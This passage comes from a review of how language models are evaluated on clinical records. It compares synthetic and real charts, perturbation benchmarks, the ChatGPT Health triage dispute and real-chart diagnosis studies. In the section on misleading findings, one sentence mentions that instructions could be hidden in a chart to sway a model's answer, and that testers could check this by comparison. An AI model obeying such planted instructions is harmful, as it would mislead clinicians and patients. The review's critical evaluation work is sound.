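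Alaa and colleagues want hospitals to do this routinely. They imagine a leaderboard that ranks tests higher as more hospitals validate them, and developers would choose tests that hospitals similar to their customers had endorsed. If hospitals published only a correlation, Hart and Bergamaschi's synthetic test would rank near the top, although it overestimated one model's recall by 28 points.

### Questions about tables

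*EHRStruct* (Yang, Zhao and Shen, 2025) compared synthetic and real data on a larger scale. It tested 20 models on 11 tasks, each with 100 questions about Synthea patients and 100 about patients in eICU, a database of real intensive care stays. On one arithmetic task, DeepSeek-V3 scored 90% with Synthea and 59% with eICU, which the paper cites as a sign that real data are harder.

However, the questions differ between the two versions of the task. In the Synthea version, models have to add a patient's income and health care expenses. In the eICU version, they have to find how much "this patient" was charged, but the paper's example shows a table of four patients without identifying which one is meant. All five OpenAI and Google models did worse on the eICU version, with GPT-4.1 falling from 84% to 11%. If the other questions resemble the example, unclear wording could explain much of the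 drop.

The results may also contain a mistake. DeepSeek-V3 has identical entries for Synthea and eICU on nine of the 11 tasks, and all four Qwen models have identical entries on all 11. Different questions would almost never produce such a match, so somebody probably copied rows from one table into the other. That makes the drop from 90% to 59% unreliable even as a description of how DeepSeek-V3 performed.

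The OpenAI and Google results don't have this problem. On the seven tasks that need only lookup or arithmetic, these five models did better on Synthea in 17 of 35 comparisons, better on eICU in 16, and equally well in two. Gemini 2.5 fell from 83% to 36% on adding up measurements, but rose from 58% to 84% on finding patients who met certain conditions. Differences between the questions seem to matter more here than whether the patients were real.

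The remaining four tasks, such as predicting whether a patient will die, require medical knowledge. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the real records in three of them. But even the best models scored between 50 and 64 on a scale where guessing scores 50, and we can learn very little about the gap from a model that is close to guessing on both kinds of record.

### How prompts and training change the gap

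The gap also depends on how somebody has set up the model. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SynthEHR-eviction*, had models classify notes about patients' housing and money problems, for example whether an eviction was pending or had happened in the past. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate categories:

| Model | Evictions, synthetic | Evictions, MIMIC | Other problems, synthetic | Other problems, MIMIC |
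|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 0.670 | 0.521 | 0.850 | 0.795 |
| GPT-4o, optimized prompt | 0.918 | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 0.920 | 0.939 | 0.965 | 0.864 |

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o scored 15 points lower on the MIMIC notes about evictions than on the synthetic ones. After software optimized the prompt's instructions and examples, the gap was four points. A hospital would presumably improve its prompt before using a model, so a test with an untuned prompt can exaggerate the gap.

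Qwen even did slightly better on the MIMIC notes about evictions than on the synthetic ones, but this result mostly compares notes altered by people with notes altered by a language model. Fewer than one in 1,000 MIMIC records mention eviction, and when a keyword search didn't find enough examples, experts wrote evictions into real notes by hand. The synthetic notes also started as real MIMIC text, which GPT-4o-mini rewrote to include the chosen problem.

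MIMIC notes already mention the other problems, such as unstable housing and lack of food, so the experts had less to add. Qwen's score on these problems fell by ten points, which is probably the better guide to what happens on real notes.

Yao and colleagues also tested the models on published case reports, which people had edited in the same way. GPT-4o with its ordinary prompt scored only 0.352 on evictions. For Qwen, replacing 30% of the synthetic training notes with case reports raised the share of correct answers on the case reports by 30 percentage points. Training on a modest amount of text from the intended setting can apparently close much of the gap in performance between synthetic and real text.

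In *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They trained small language models to work out from clinic letters how often a patient has seizures. One model trained on real London letters scored 0.782 on other real letters but 0.513 on synthetic ones. Models tend to do best on the kind of text they were trained on, whether or not it is real. Some of the drop may also come from the answer key for the synthetic letters, which counts "multiple" seizures as three. A model trained only on clinicians' labels could not have learned this rule.

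Their results also show that the mix of cases can hide a drop in performance on real letters. A model trained only on synthetic letters scored 0.755 on 300 real letters and 0.738 on 1,166 synthetic ones. But 54% of the real letters gave no usable seizure frequency, compared with 27% of the synthetic letters, and the models were good at recognizing such letters. On 150 real letters with a more even mix, the same model scored 0.625.

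We can use the gap formula to estimate the effect. The paper gives results by category for a Llama model with almost the same overall score on the real letters, 0.757. If the categories had been as common in the real letters as in the synthetic ones, it would have scored about 0.66. With the same mix, the real letters were probably about eight points harder than the synthetic ones, although the raw scores make them look two points easier.

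The way Gan and colleagues checked their letters may explain some of those eight points. GPT-5 wrote the letters, then read each one and tried to recover the intended answer. The researchers discarded any letter where it failed, keeping 15,099 of 17,315. This is a sensible way to remove letters with a wrong answer key, but in an early trial the failures were concentrated among the more complicated descriptions. A test set filtered this way contains too few of the cases that are hard for models.

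The largest drops come from much simpler programs. In *Measuring the gap*, Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026) trained small text taggers to find the names, dates, addresses and contact details that hospitals must remove before sharing notes. Taggers trained on 20,000 synthetic notes had F1 scores between 0.875 and 0.998 on new synthetic notes, but between 0.027 (for addresses) and 0.430 (for dates) on real clinical notes. The synthetic notes were two or three sentences long, while the real ones averaged about 60.

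The check that Cronbach and Meehl proposed for coached pupils can be applied to this study. When Cornelius and Rinaldi increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 synthetic notes, the score for addresses rose from 0.880 to 0.997 on synthetic notes, but only from 0.011 to 0.027 on real ones. Nearly all of the taggers' gain from the extra training was specific to synthetic notes.

Taggers trained on real legal documents did worse on the clinical notes than taggers trained on synthetic data for names, dates and contact details, and better only for addresses. Differences in setting could presumably also make a model that does well at one hospital somewhat less accurate at another, even though both sets of charts are real.

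Cornelius and Rinaldi also looked for a way to predict the loss without labeled real notes. They compared the training and test texts on 24 measures. The best measures, based on how often words and word pairs occur, had a correlation of 0.54 with the loss in F1, so they account for about 29% of its variation. Differences in punctuation and capital letters showed no clear pattern. A hospital could compare word frequencies to check whether a test set is unlike its own notes, but not to estimate how many errors to expect.

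### Extraction and reasoning

Almost all of this evidence comes from extraction tasks, in which the models had to find a tumor type, a seizure frequency or a name, or classify a statement about someone's housing. Most of the *EHRStruct* tasks are lookup and arithmetic. Only the MedQA experiment and a few of the *EHRStruct* tasks require medical reasoning, and neither gives a trustworthy estimate of the gap. We have fairly good evidence that models extract less from real text than from synthetic snippets, but very little about whether they also reason worse.

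But a model has to extract the facts from a chart before it can reason about them. Suppose a decision depends on three facts, and the model finds each one as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro found values in the breast cancer study. If its misses are independent, it will find all three facts 94% of the time on synthetic cases (0.978³) and 67% of the time on real ones (0.877³). The gap grows from 10 points for one fact to 26 for all three, without any difference in reasoning. The true difference may be smaller, because misses probably cluster in the same difficult charts and a model can sometimes reach the right decision with a fact missing.

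None of these comparisons includes a leading model from 2026. The newest general models are GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 family, from 2025. In the breast cancer study, the better models had smaller gaps, so today's gap on that task is probably below ten points. This is weaker evidence about tasks that involve a whole chart, which no study here tested on both synthetic and real material.

### A fairer comparison

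A fair test would begin with real charts and build a synthetic counterpart for each one from the same facts. Liu and colleagues came close with their rewritten notes, but no single program had to read both the originals and the rewritten versions. For the man with black stools, a tester could prepare four versions of the record:

- his forty notes as the clinics wrote them
- the same forty notes, each reworded by a language model
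- a synthetic chart that a language model writes from a list of his diagnoses, drugs and dates
- a two-line vignette.

Each model would answer the same questions about every version, such as which blood thinner the man takes now and whether vitamin K would help if he is bleeding. The first question tests extraction, while the second also needs some medical reasoning. The prompt, the answer format, the marking and the way refusals are counted would stay the same throughout. Nobody would train the models on any version.

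Two clinicians would have to agree on the answers from the original notes and then check that each version still contains the evidence, such as the switch to apixaban.

If a model does worse on the original notes than on the reworded ones, the cause is the wording, along with anything else the rewriting tidied up. If it does well on the synthetic chart but badly on the reworded notes, the likely causes are the repetition, contradictions and scattered facts in those notes. The mix of cases can't affect the result, because every real chart has one reworded and one synthetic counterpart.

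Pairing the charts also reduces the number of patients the study needs. Suppose a model fails only on the real chart for 12% of patients and only on the synthetic chart for 2%. About 110 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A hospital would need far more patients to measure the gap separately for each type of documentation defect.

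## Experiments that change one feature of a case

Comparisons of real and synthetic records rarely show which difference between them caused a model's errors. A tester can find out by changing a single feature of a case and running the model on both versions.

In some experiments, the tester changes a detail that shouldn't affect the correct answer and counts how many of the model's answers change. In others, the tester changes one decisive fact so that a different answer becomes correct, then checks whether the model gives the new answer.

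### A small example of each

Suppose a tester asks which blood thinner the man with black stools takes now. The correct answer is apixaban, because his cardiologist stopped the warfarin in May. The tester then adds three more copies of the outdated January medication list and asks again. The correct answer is the same, so if the model's answer changes from apixaban to warfarin, the repetition caused the error.

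A tester might run the same experiment on 100 charts and find that the model gets 90 right before the lists are added and 88 right afterward. Accuracy fell by only two points, but 16 answers could have changed, with eight going from right to wrong, six from wrong to right, and two from one wrong answer to another. The number of changed answers shows how unstable the model is, and the drop in accuracy shows how much harm the lists did overall. The tester should also run the original charts twice. If five answers change without any edit, the lists probably explain only about 11 of the 16 changes.

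The tester could change a decisive fact by rewriting the May note so that the cardiologist considered apixaban but kept the man on warfarin. The tester then asks the model, for each chart, whether vitamin K would counter the man's blood thinner. The right answer is no for the original chart and yes for the edited one. A model that assumes such patients take apixaban would answer no both times and score 50%, or zero if the tester gives credit only when both answers are right.

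A tester needs both experiments. A model that ignored the chart and always said "apixaban" would look perfectly stable in the first one.

### Text that adds nothing

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran several experiments of this kind on MedEVM, a test they built from 1,050 published case reports. They split each report into about 26 facts and gave a model the facts one at a time, with a list of ten possible diagnoses. After each fact, the model could wait or give a diagnosis. Its first diagnosis was final, and a model that waited until the facts ran out got no credit.

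The researchers then inserted text that added no diagnostic information. It repeated a fact, paraphrased an earlier one, or made an irrelevant statement (one used in a related experiment was "The weather is sunny today"). Between 8.3% and 31.7% of outcomes changed, depending on the model and the kind of text. The table averages the results across the three kinds of text and also shows the results when the models had to follow a structured checking procedure.

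| Model | Outcomes changed by added text | Original cases with no diagnosis | Outcomes changed, with checking procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.8% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.8% | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.3% | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.2% | 39.3% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.0% | 59.8% | 3.3% |

Feng and colleagues counted a change when the model replaced one disease with another, and also when it gave a diagnosis in one version of a case but none in the other. The two least stable models were also the two that most often gave no diagnosis, so some of their instability probably comes from switching between giving a diagnosis and giving none.

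The kind of text made almost no difference. For Claude Opus 4.8, repeated facts changed 30.8% of outcomes, irrelevant statements 30.6%, and paraphrases 31.5%. In a separate check on nine models, giving the ten diagnoses different letters changed between 9.7% and 28.8% of outcomes. These models seem sensitive to almost any edit, but we can't tell how much of the instability comes from clutter without knowing how often outcomes change when the unchanged cases are rerun.

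Each insertion in the related experiment was also only a single item, whereas about half of all the words in Penn Medicine's records are duplicates. A model that handles one repeated sentence might still fail when the same wrong list appears 25 times.

### What the checking procedure does

The procedure makes it harder for a model to give a diagnosis without evidence. First, software looks up pages in a reference collection, compiled from other case reports, of findings that tell similar diseases apart. The model reads these pages with the patient's facts and either proposes a diagnosis or waits for the next fact. A second call to the same model reviews any proposal and has to explain why the facts favor this diagnosis over the others, quoting those facts. A program then checks that each quotation appears word for word in the patient's record. If the review or the quotation check fails, the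 model has to wait.

With this procedure, added text changed only 1.1% to 3.8% of outcomes, and accuracy rose by between 12 and 51 percentage points. The models also gave a diagnosis far more often, which probably explains part of the improvement in stability. It can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.8-27B rarely failed to answer before and still became much more stable. A stable model can still be wrong, as Qwen3-32B changed few of its outcomes under the procedure but failed on 37% of the cases.

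Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gain in accuracy, from 34.2% to 85.3%, mostly because the original test badly underestimated its diagnostic ability. Without the procedure, the model diagnosed only about 40% of the cases, but about 85% of those diagnoses were right. On a subset of 200 cases, Feng and colleagues removed the procedure's medical help (the reference pages and the review) and kept only its response format and a shorter record of the model's previous actions. Claude's accuracy still doubled, from 37.5% to 75.0%. The other four models did slightly worse under the same conditions.

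The procedure also helped much less when models received a whole question at once, which is how they would usually receive a chart. On one set of diagnosis questions, it changed accuracy by between -0.6 and +4.1 points. So it seems to help models mainly with deciding when to answer, and nobody has shown that it makes them equally stable on long charts.

### The order of the facts

Changing the order of the facts had a larger effect than adding text. Feng and colleagues tested nine models by shuffling everything that came before the fact that first ruled out the other nine diagnoses. This changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of outcomes, depending on the model.

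Comparing all cases overstates how much order matters, because many models answered before they had read everything. If a model gives its diagnosis after ten facts, shuffling changes which ten it has seen, and a different answer may be reasonable. A fairer comparison uses only cases where the model waited for the decisive fact in both versions and so had read the same evidence. For eight of the nine models, outcomes differed between the two versions in 6.2% to 20.6% of these cases. The ninth, Qwen3-8B, waited that long in only seven cases. Even this lower range is a concern for real charts, where the order of the notes may depend on how the hospital's software exports them.

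Answering too early was a bigger problem. On average, the decisive fact came 21st out of 26. When seven of the models reasoned at length before each decision, they gave a diagnosis before that point in 94% to almost 100% of cases. Feng and colleagues then took the cases that the models had answered early without the extra reasoning, and reran them with any diagnosis blocked until the decisive fact arrived. Accuracy on those cases rose by 30 to 48 points. The models could often recognize the disease once they had the evidence, but had answered without it. Hospital software couldn't use the same block, because it couldn't identify the decisive fact.

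An April 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* also revealed cases in stages, testing 21 models on 29 vignettes. The models failed more than 80% of the time when listing possible diagnoses early on, but did much better on the final diagnosis. The two failure rates are hard to compare because an early list can contain several reasonable diseases, while a final diagnosis is usually a single answer. If the marking requires a complete list, a model that misses one of five possibilities fails, just like a model that gets all five wrong. Many of the lists could then be useful despite the 80% failure rate.

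### Findings that point to the wrong disease

Feng and colleagues also planted misleading findings in 318 of their cases. In one, a 56-year-old man was slowly losing his hearing because of a fungus ball in his middle ear. The researchers added an abnormal eardrum test result, which made trapped fluid a more plausible explanation until a tissue sample showed the fungus.

Without the checking procedure, the share of cases in which a model gave the planted wrong diagnosis before the correcting evidence arrived ranged from 27.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The procedure reduced these rates to between 6.0% and 15.5%. Claude's rate may have been lower partly because it seldom gave any diagnosis. All the models often erred by committing to a diagnosis too early. Trapped fluid may have been a sensible guess before the tissue sample, but a careful doctor would have treated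 it as only a guess.

The more worrying result came when the researchers added misleading findings after the decisive fact, when the model already had enough evidence to reject them. The models ranked the correct diagnosis first 4 to 18 points less often with strongly misleading findings than with weakly misleading ones of the same type and format, so the mere presence of an extra finding can't explain the difference.

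Each planted finding had to fit the rest of the case, so it was misleading but not false. MedEVM therefore doesn't test whether a model can decide which of two contradictory sources to rely on, as it must with the man's January medication list. May and colleagues came closer to testing this with their altered cancer letters, but they tested only one model.

Someone could also hide instructions in a chart to influence a model's answer. Testers can check whether this works by comparing the model's answers with and without the instructions.

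### Changing one decisive fact

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when a small change to a case makes a different diagnosis correct. Three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, birth and children's illnesses, in the words of a patient or parent. In one case, a mother describes a ten-day-old baby who refuses to eat. To make the second case in each pair, the clinicians altered as few details of the first as they could to change the diagnosis, for example by making a symptom more severe, changing its timing, or adding a risk factor.

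Their main measure is the "Bias Trap Rate", the share of pairs in which a model fails the changed case after getting the original right. The last column below, calculated from the first, shows how often a model would get both cases right if they were equally hard and unrelated.

| Model | Original case right | Bias Trap Rate | Both right | Both right if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% | 30.0% |
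| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% | 67.2% |

Adewuyi and colleagues stress that accuracy on the original cases overstates how often models get both the original and the changed version right. The gap ranges from 17 to 31 points across the systems in their table, though they give 16 to 28 in the text. Most of this gap would occur with any two questions, because getting two answers right is harder than getting one right. GPT-5.4 loses 20 points, and it would lose about 17 of them even if the two questions in each pair were unrelated.

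The paper interprets the failures as fixation, in which a model keeps its first diagnosis when the facts no longer support it. But the Bias Trap Rate counts every wrong answer to the changed case, including new mistakes. For one system based on GPT-4o, the paper gives enough detail to check whether getting the original right made the system more likely to fail the changed case. It failed 60 of the 167 changed cases whose originals it had got right (35.9%) and 18 of the 50 whose originals it had got wrong (36.0%).

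Those rates are almost identical, so they give no sign of a trap, but they don't rule one out. A model that knows a topic well should do better on both cases in a pair, and this could cancel out the effect of fixation. To settle this, the paper would have to report how often the wrong answer to the changed case was the original diagnosis. The results do show that the changed cases were harder for this system, which got 77% of the originals right and 64% of the changed cases.

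Adewuyi and colleagues also found a likely cause of failure in systems that look up reference text before they answer. The two versions of a case are so similar that an ordinary search returns nearly the same passages for both, and those passages may not mention the detail that matters. Their own system lists the patient's key facts, checks which ones the passages fail to cover, and searches for those separately. With this system, there were ten fewer pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the original right but failed the changed version, which lowered the Bias Trap Rate from 25.8% to 20.3%. The gain is modest, the test used 217 pairs, and another Claude model graded the answers. The same search problem could affect software that searches charts. A search for the man's blood thinner might return many copies of the January list and miss the one note that corrects it.

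### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health advice service for consumers, on January 7, 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it judges urgency (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added results such as laboratory values and vital signs. They made 16 variants of each version by varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether family or friends had made a remark about the symptoms. This gave 960 responses.

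ChatGPT Health had to answer with one of four letters, which stood for monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, it recommended care that wasn't urgent enough (under-triage). This figure attracted wide attention, but it comes from only 64 of the 960 responses, all based on two scenarios: an asthma attack that didn't fully respond to an inhaler, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood.

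One of the journal's reviewers objected that near-identical variants make a test look much larger than it is. In its replies to the reviewers, Ramaswamy's team acknowledged that the emergency sample was small and added four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reaction. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 variants of these to the emergency department. Pooling them with the original two scenarios lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate estimates how often the service fails real users in emergencies, because the researchers didn't choose the scenarios to match the emergencies users have.

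The comparisons between variants are more reliable because only one feature changes at a time. In cases where two adjacent levels of urgency were both acceptable, a remark playing down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, but 30 of the 32 changed recommendations stayed within the acceptable range. In the clearer urgent and emergency cases, under-triage was no more common with the remark than without it.

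Adding test results raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly because ChatGPT Health stopped sending people with minor problems to the doctor. The results could also be falsely reassuring. ChatGPT Health never under-triaged ketoacidosis when given symptoms alone, but it did so in 5 of 16 responses when test results were added, and some of its explanations cited the normal values.

The oddest effect was on whether a banner with a crisis line appeared. For a man with thoughts of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on his risk. The effect was reversed in another scenario, where the banner appeared in all 16 responses when results were included and in seven when they were not. Testing only one pair of cases would have suggested a simple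 rule that the other pairs contradict.

### How much the answer format explains

OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors. In their message, the researchers told ChatGPT Health to use only the information provided, to pick one letter, and to answer even if it would normally ask questions. The reviewers had raised this too, and Ramaswamy replied that the team hadn't tested any other wording.

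In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested other wordings, but on other models, because ChatGPT Health isn't available in Australia. In their first experiment, five models read 17 new scenarios and averaged 63.6% with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% with ordinary patient messages. The effect on the asthma case was much larger. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

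On this evidence, the letters looked like the cause of the problem. But language models had written the new scenarios under a physician's direction, and the ketoacidosis patient was much sicker than the original one, so this was not a close replication. Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave six models the 60 original cases in their basic form, and the direction reversed:

| Patient's message | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
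|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Free text now looked worst, especially for emergencies. All of these under-triaged answers told the patient to get care the same day, but the four-letter scale has no such option, so the two language models that marked the answers counted them as "within 24 to 48 hours". Of the free-text answers, 60% made the decision to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient was supposed to check or report. In a real conversation, the patient could reply and get firmer advice, but a single-message test doesn't allow that.

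The dispute is partly about medicine, not just measurement, because it is unclear whether same-day care is good enough for an asthma attack that could get worse within hours. The three physicians who set the original answers thought it was an emergency. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team rated 20 of 23 free-text answers as safe, but the sample was small and chosen partly because the two markers disagreed about those answers, and the physician is one of the paper's authors.

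Format can't explain the whole 52% either. The six other models received the same instructions and did much better on the same emergencies. The figures for ChatGPT Health come from the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*:

| Emergency case | Under-triaged by ChatGPT Health | Under-triaged by six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
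| Asthma, with results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 33 of 64 (52%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

The comparison is inexact because the other models saw only the basic form of each case, without the reassuring remarks and obstacles to care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing their 17% with ChatGPT Health's result on the same four basic cases, where it under-triaged one in four. But that 25% comes from only four responses, and one of them was unrepresentative. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the symptoms-only asthma case in 15 of its 16 variants, all but the basic form.

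Reassuring remarks from family or friends can also strongly affect some models' recommendations. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 variants of the symptoms-only emergencies. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for ketoacidosis in all eight variants without a remark, but in only one of the eight with a remark. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in every variant. Claude's results are stronger evidence that reassurance can make a model's advice dangerous than anything Ramaswamy and colleagues found in ChatGPT Health's emergency responses.

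Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that 52% is, if anything, too low for real use, because their cases were complete and well organized and real patients leave things out. The six models did slightly better on the rewritten messages when they answered with a letter, so those results don't support the argument as far as style goes. But the rewriting kept every fact, and a frightened patient would leave some out. Ramaswamy and colleagues also didn't allow questions, which a good adviser could use to recover missing facts. Missing facts could make results worse in real use and questions could make them better, and only trials with actual users can show which effect is larger.

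Neither team let ChatGPT Health answer the emergency cases in its own words, so the central question is still open. Results for newer models suggest that under-triage is less common but hasn't gone away. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses about breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. These results come from different cases with different marking, so they don't show how much any model has improved since January.

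### Planted and natural defects

In the gap formula, this kind of experiment estimates how much a defect raises a model's error rate e, but not p, the share of charts that have the defect. Suppose adding an outdated drug to the medication list causes a harmful error in 10% of charts. If 22% of a hospital's patients have such a drug on their list, as in the small Dutch study of transplant patients, the defect would add about 2.2 harmful errors per 100 patients. If only 5% do, it would add 0.5.

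Even that calculation assumes that planted defects mislead a model as often as natural ones do, when they may do so more often or less. A tester who wants a clear result may plant something unusually misleading. Feng and colleagues did this on purpose with their stronger findings, and they also removed cases that looked too easy. A natural error might be less convincing because an old date or a passing comment in another note shows that it is wrong. But it might also have spread to 25 notes in slightly different forms, which few testers would take the trouble to reproduce.

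Defects in real charts also occur together. The man's January list does little harm to a careful reader as long as the cardiologist's May note is in the chart. If the note is missing, the incorrect list becomes the best evidence available. A tester who adds the list in one experiment and removes the note in another, each time starting from an otherwise complete chart, would never test the two defects together. Patients with many doctors probably have more of both defects, so the combination may be more common than it would be if the two occurred independently.

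To find out whether planted defects are realistic, testers could collect outdated lists from a hospital's own charts and record how often each was copied and how far it was from the correction. They could then plant lists with the same pattern in charts that had no outdated lists. If the model's error rate is similar on the natural and the planted lists, the hospital can rely on planted ones for later tests. Testers could also look for pairs of real charts that differ in one important respect, as the SUP-MIMIC test does, though the two patients will always differ in other ways too.

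## Tests on real patient charts

Real charts already contain defects in their natural combinations, so testers don't have to plant them. In the best-known test on real charts, which used records of emergency patients in Boston, a model did better than physicians who read the same records. This suggests that language models don't generally do badly on untidy records.

### Emergency patients in Boston

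In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced internal medicine physicians on 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Their earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), gives more detail on the method. The researchers picked patients at random from those seen over a two-week period and admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. They took text directly from each record as it stood at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after the emergency physician's evaluation, and on admission.

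At each stage, o1 and the two physicians listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored every list from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 meant the list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

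The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained little more than the nurse's note and the vital signs. At that stage, o1 succeeded on 51 patients and the physicians on 42 and 38. Because the sample was small, o1's true success rate there could be anywhere from about 56% to 77%. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

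The two graders made the answer key by reading each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and then agreeing on a final diagnosis, so they could use later visits to catch earlier mistakes. To hide who had written each list of diagnoses, software reduced it to disease names and a language model spelled out the abbreviations. An emergency physician compared 100 converted lists with the originals and found one error.

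Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding worked, because one grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. However, the first grader also identified the source correctly for 15.2% of the lists. If both figures are shares of all the lists, as they appear to be, about 93% of this grader's guesses were right. The blinding wasn't complete, but the grader probably identified too few lists to explain o1's lead at triage.

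Adam Rodman, one of the graders and a senior member of the team, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The evidence supports this broad conclusion for diagnosis, because o1 did well even though nobody chose these patients for their teaching value or wrote their notes for a test.

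But the text came from the current visit, and the items the team collected don't include notes from earlier years, so these were not long charts. Many contradictions also didn't matter for the task. For the man with black stools, a model that listed bleeding from the stomach or bowel would probably get full marks whether it thought he took warfarin or apixaban. Confusing the two drugs would matter for the next decision, whether to give him vitamin K. Brodeur and colleagues also tested treatment decisions, but only on five vignettes.

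Some of the text also contained other people's conclusions. The triage data included a presumptive diagnosis, and the admission data included the admitting doctors' assessment and plan. The comparison with the two physicians is still fair because they read the same text, but the 81.6% partly reflects how well o1 used a diagnosis that someone else had already made.

The sample also leaves out everyone who went home from the emergency department, so it can't show how often o1 would suggest a serious disease in a patient with a minor problem. Outside experts raised other limits in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion from text, not to make decisions in real time. Wei Xing, who works on AI at the University of Sheffield, noted that the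 paper doesn't analyze which patients the model got wrong. The model could fail more often on older patients, for example, and the average wouldn't show it.

The o1 model dates from December 2024, so the results probably understate what current models can do with the same notes.

### A replayed emergency department

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system could decide what information to gather, whereas the model in the Boston study only had to read. The system, MIRA, works inside a simulated record system built from the MIMIC-IV charts of real emergency patients, each of whom had one of eight diseases. A language model plays the patient and uses the history in the patient's chart to answer MIRA's questions. MIRA can order an examination, blood tests or a scan, and receives the real patient's result from the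 first 24 hours. It then makes a diagnosis and orders treatment.

MIRA got the diagnosis right for 88.9% of 574 patients. It missed only two of 148 cases of appendicitis, but its accuracy was 77.6% for urinary tract infections and 72.4% for pneumonia. The team also had physicians diagnose 311 of the patients using the same system. On these patients, MIRA scored 87.8%, four board-certified physicians scored 78.1%, and a second group of four residents and two board-certified physicians scored 71.1%.

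Part of MIRA's lead may come from thoroughness. It ordered 51% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, while the board-certified physicians ordered 28%. Requesting another result takes a program almost no time, but a doctor working through dozens of simulated patients may not bother. This thoroughness would still be useful in a hospital, as long as the tests are cheap and safe.

The physicians' scores are surprisingly low given how the researchers chose the cases. They kept a patient only if the emergency department's diagnosis on admission corresponded to the final one, so the doctors who treated these patients would score close to 100% by the same standard. Experienced physicians probably did so much worse in the simulation because it lacked something doctors normally use, such as the sight of the patient or a familiar computer system. MIRA's higher score in the simulation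 is therefore weaker evidence than outperforming physicians who are treating real patients.

The same rule removed every patient whom the emergency department had admitted under a completely different diagnosis. Ferber and colleagues excluded these patients because some diseases only become recognizable later in a stay. But patients whom the first doctors misdiagnosed would also benefit most from a second opinion, and the test doesn't measure how MIRA would do on them.

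One of MIRA's other tasks is similar to the problem of the January medication list. It had to record the drugs that each patient took at home. It listed 95.2% of the drugs in the hospital's record, and 99.6% of its entries were correct. These are excellent scores for copying a list, but the answer key was the hospital's own list. If that list still included warfarin after a patient had stopped taking it, a system would be marked right for entering the drug and wrong for leaving it out.

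The simulated patients were also easier to question than real ones. When the researchers rephrased a question, the simulated patient's answer agreed with the first answer 99.4% of the time. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that real people in an emergency department leave things out and contradict themselves.

### What has changed since 2024

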